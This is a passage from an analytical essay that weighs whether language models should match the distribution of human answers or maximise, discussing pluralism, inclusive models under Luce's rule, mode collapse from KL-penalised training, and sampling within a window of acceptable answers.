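In some uses, the task is to match a population. A researcher who tries out a survey on a language model before paying for human respondents needs 60% of the simulated answers to be A if 60% of people would say A. The same applies to simulating how a crowd of drivers or voters would behave. The simulation should also reproduce the population's mistakes, so if real bookkeepers get a tenth of their sums wrong, simulated bookkeepers should too.

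Training on preferences seems to make models worse at matching the distribution of people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in several countries, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from American answers was 0.37 before the training that turns a model into an assistant and 0.53 after it. American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart. These are old models, but the distance increased after training in nearly all the comparisons.

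For an ordinary assistant, Sorensen and colleagues argue more broadly for pluralism. They say systems should reflect human diversity, and cite research in which outcomes became less fair when many decision-makers relied on the same algorithm. Such an effect can't be seen in any single vote. If an assistant suggests topic A to each of a thousand students, each may be happy with it, but they will write a thousand essays on A. This is a good reason for variety, but not for any particular proportions. Suggesting A, B and C equally often would produce more variety than copying a 60/30/10 vote.

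Sorensen and colleagues also say that randomness is unwelcome in tightly controlled settings such as customer support, and that a distributional target requires choosing a population. It isn't obvious whose distribution a general assistant with users worldwide should match, and for many open-ended questions nobody has measured one.

A model can also match the choices of a whole population while being seriously wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall 50–50 split.

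### Inclusive language models

Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, base their argument for matching on how developers compare models. Usually, people see one answer from each model, and the model with more votes wins. Arumugam and colleagues prove that for any model, there is one that always gives the same answer to a given question and wins at least as often on average. They call such models agglomerative. An inclusive model instead gives each answer as often as a randomly chosen person would pick it from all possible answers.

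A different score has been proposed to reward inclusive models. After each vote between two answers, the probability the model gave the winner is divided by the total probability it gave the two answers, and the model's score is the logarithm of the result. If a third of people prefer B and the model never gives B, its score becomes minus infinity the first time B wins a vote. When votes follow Luce's rule, the inclusive model has the best expected score.

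They also show why the lost information matters. Suppose 60% of a café's customers like drink A best, 30% like B and 10% like C. Stocking only A is worth 1 for each customer who likes A best and 0 for the others, while stocking all three is worth 0.9 for every customer, after costs. The owner repeatedly asks a model for a random customer's favourite. If the model always outputs A, stocking only A looks better than stocking all three because it seems to be worth 1 per customer, but it is actually worth 0.6. Asking more often doesn't help. Arumugam and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can reach at least a third of the maximum value.

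The owner could get the same information by asking the model what share of customers prefers each drink. Models seem better at stating these shares than at sampling from them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should have been equally likely, more than 94% of calls to a model returned the same one. The café example therefore shows that a model should retain the distribution, but not that it should answer ordinary questions by sampling from it.

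Arumugam and colleagues' other main example does support varied answers. A writer asks for an article, reads a few dozen versions and keeps the best, which only helps if the versions differ. The writer could instead describe exactly what they want, but Arumugam and colleagues reply that much of the value of these systems is that they spare people that effort. Asking for several different articles would also help, but people are poor judges of whether a set of samples is properly random, so their votes on such sets would be a bad way to train a system to produce them.

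Xu, Dong and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023). Their method fits the language model directly to the votes under Luce's rule, using the model's own probabilities as the weights. Dumoulin and colleagues later analysed this approach.

In a test with two possible one-token answers, the model initially gave the less popular answer 23% of the time, and the target was a third. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could not reach the target at any penalty strength, because the reward only lowers the odds of the less popular answer relative to the starting model. A weak penalty let that answer's probability fall towards zero, and a strong one held it near 23%. The inclusive method reached the target. Xu and colleagues present the test as a teaching example and leave systems of practical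 size to later work. A version of the inclusive method in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) adds a KL penalty, which would pull the model back towards its starting distribution.

More recent methods work with full-sized language models. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models on tasks chosen to improve how well the models match distributions, and describes itself as the first method to improve on pretrained models in this respect. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a model generate personas and their perspectives, then uses these to estimate how a population would answer a survey. It doesn't train on survey results, and its estimates were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the real shares of each answer than those of an earlier method, Modular Pluralism. This comparison used fixed survey options, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would express each view in the right proportion when it writes freely.

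*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that models can also be more varied than their target distribution, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it whether they start with too much variety or too little. Matching a chosen distribution therefore looks increasingly feasible, so the harder problem is choosing the distribution.

### Copying people's errors

The obvious objection to matching is that the system will copy a biased sampler's errors, such as the bookkeeper's wrong totals or the annotators' taste for typical text.

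A defender can reply that maximising may do worse, because it can amplify a bias in the votes that matching would only reproduce. Suppose a base model chooses between two equally good poems, writing the more typical one 70% of the time. If raters favour typical text with weight $\alpha = 0.5$, that poem gets 60% of the votes, and a system that matches the votes gives it 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that under KL-penalised training with penalty strength $\beta$, the policy's probabilities for equally good answers are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the power is 6, and the system gives the typical poem 99.4% of the time.

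This reply is strong for poems but not for facts. Suppose 70% of raters choose the right answer to a question. A system that matches that split is wrong 30% of the time, while one that maximises is always right. If 70% choose the wrong answer, the matching system is wrong 70% of the time and the maximising one is always wrong. Matching is therefore 30 percentage points less accurate than maximising in the first case and 30 points more accurate in the second. With majorities of equal size, maximising makes fewer errors as long as majorities are right more often than wrong.

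Another reply is to correct the sampler first. In the earlier example of biased sampling, B was better by 1, but the defaults led most people to choose A. Removing the defaults leaves a distribution that gives B 73% of the time and A 27%, which is an improvement if the developer knows the defaults. But A's 27% share depends on the raters' temperature. If the same people had read more carefully and halved their temperature, A's corrected share would be 12%. The raters' haste gives users no reason to want the worse answer more often.

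If the remaining variation is error, a thorough correction removes it too, and the system always gives the better answer, as it should under the ordering account. Matching remains after the correction only where the variation reflects real disagreement or a wish for variety.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, applied after training, is to prompt a model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. But it doesn't recover what people want. When asked for US states this way, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. This distribution reflects what people produce, and a teacher who needs a random state for a quiz has no reason to favour the states people write about most.

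### Quality no better than human

Copying people also seems to limit a system to their level. If raters are right 70% of the time, a system that matches them is right 70% of the time, however many votes it learns from. If the raters' mistakes are independent, a developer who instead takes the majority verdict of 25 of them would be right 98% of the time.

The limit is less severe than it appears, because votes reflect people's judgment, which is often better than their own work. Someone might write a good answer only 20% of the time but pick a good answer over a bad one 90% of the time. A system that gave each of those two answers as often as the person picks it would give the good one 90% of the time, so it would write much better than the person, though it would not be a better judge.

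A varied system can also do better when somebody selects from its output. If each draft has a 10% chance of being excellent, Arumugam and colleagues' writer has a 92% chance of finding an excellent one among 24. But the user must have time to read the drafts and be able to recognise the best one. Nobody chooses between drafts when a coding agent works unattended overnight. A reward model could do the choosing, but picking its highest-scoring draft is a way of maximising.

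### Sampling only among acceptable answers

A compromise is to exclude bad answers before matching any proportions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this for opinions that are common but harmful: the developer defines a window of reasonable answers, and the system matches the population only within it. If $W$ is the window and $p$ the population's distribution, the system gives each answer $y$ in $W$ with probability

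$$\frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y' \in W} p(y')}$$

and never gives the others. For a sum, the window contains only the right total, so the system always gives it. The listener's window contains both jazz and folk, and the 60–40 split survives. If C turned out to contain a factual error in the three-answer example, the system would give A 67% of the time and B 33%. The window also keeps out the billion strings of gibberish that would otherwise swamp the good answers.

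This reply addresses both copied errors and low quality, but it relies on the ordering account, because the developer has to rank acceptable answers above unacceptable ones. Votes alone don't show where to draw that line. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Taken literally, the second condition would make a popular misconception reasonable. They allow further restrictions, such as safety rules, and separately define a correct answer as one that somebody can conclusively verify or that an overwhelming majority accepts. A developer could use that definition to accept only the correct answer whenever there is one.

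The proportions within the window still need a justification. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026) rescales rewards so that training gives substantial probability to all high-reward answers, and reports greater diversity and better performance for both language models and models of chemicals. It doesn't try to copy how often people choose each answer. Spreading probability this way is probably the better target for a chemist looking for promising molecules, since being picked by more people doesn't make a molecule more worth testing.

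On contested questions, a model may not need to sample one view if it can present the whole Overton window. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several defensible views in one answer, whereas Modular Pluralism needed a set of community-specific models and another model to summarise their output. A user who asked about car-free streets would see every view in the window, including the one that only 20% of residents hold. The danger is false balance, where a fringe position looks as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, so that each user would see the population's distribution of views instead of a random draw from it.
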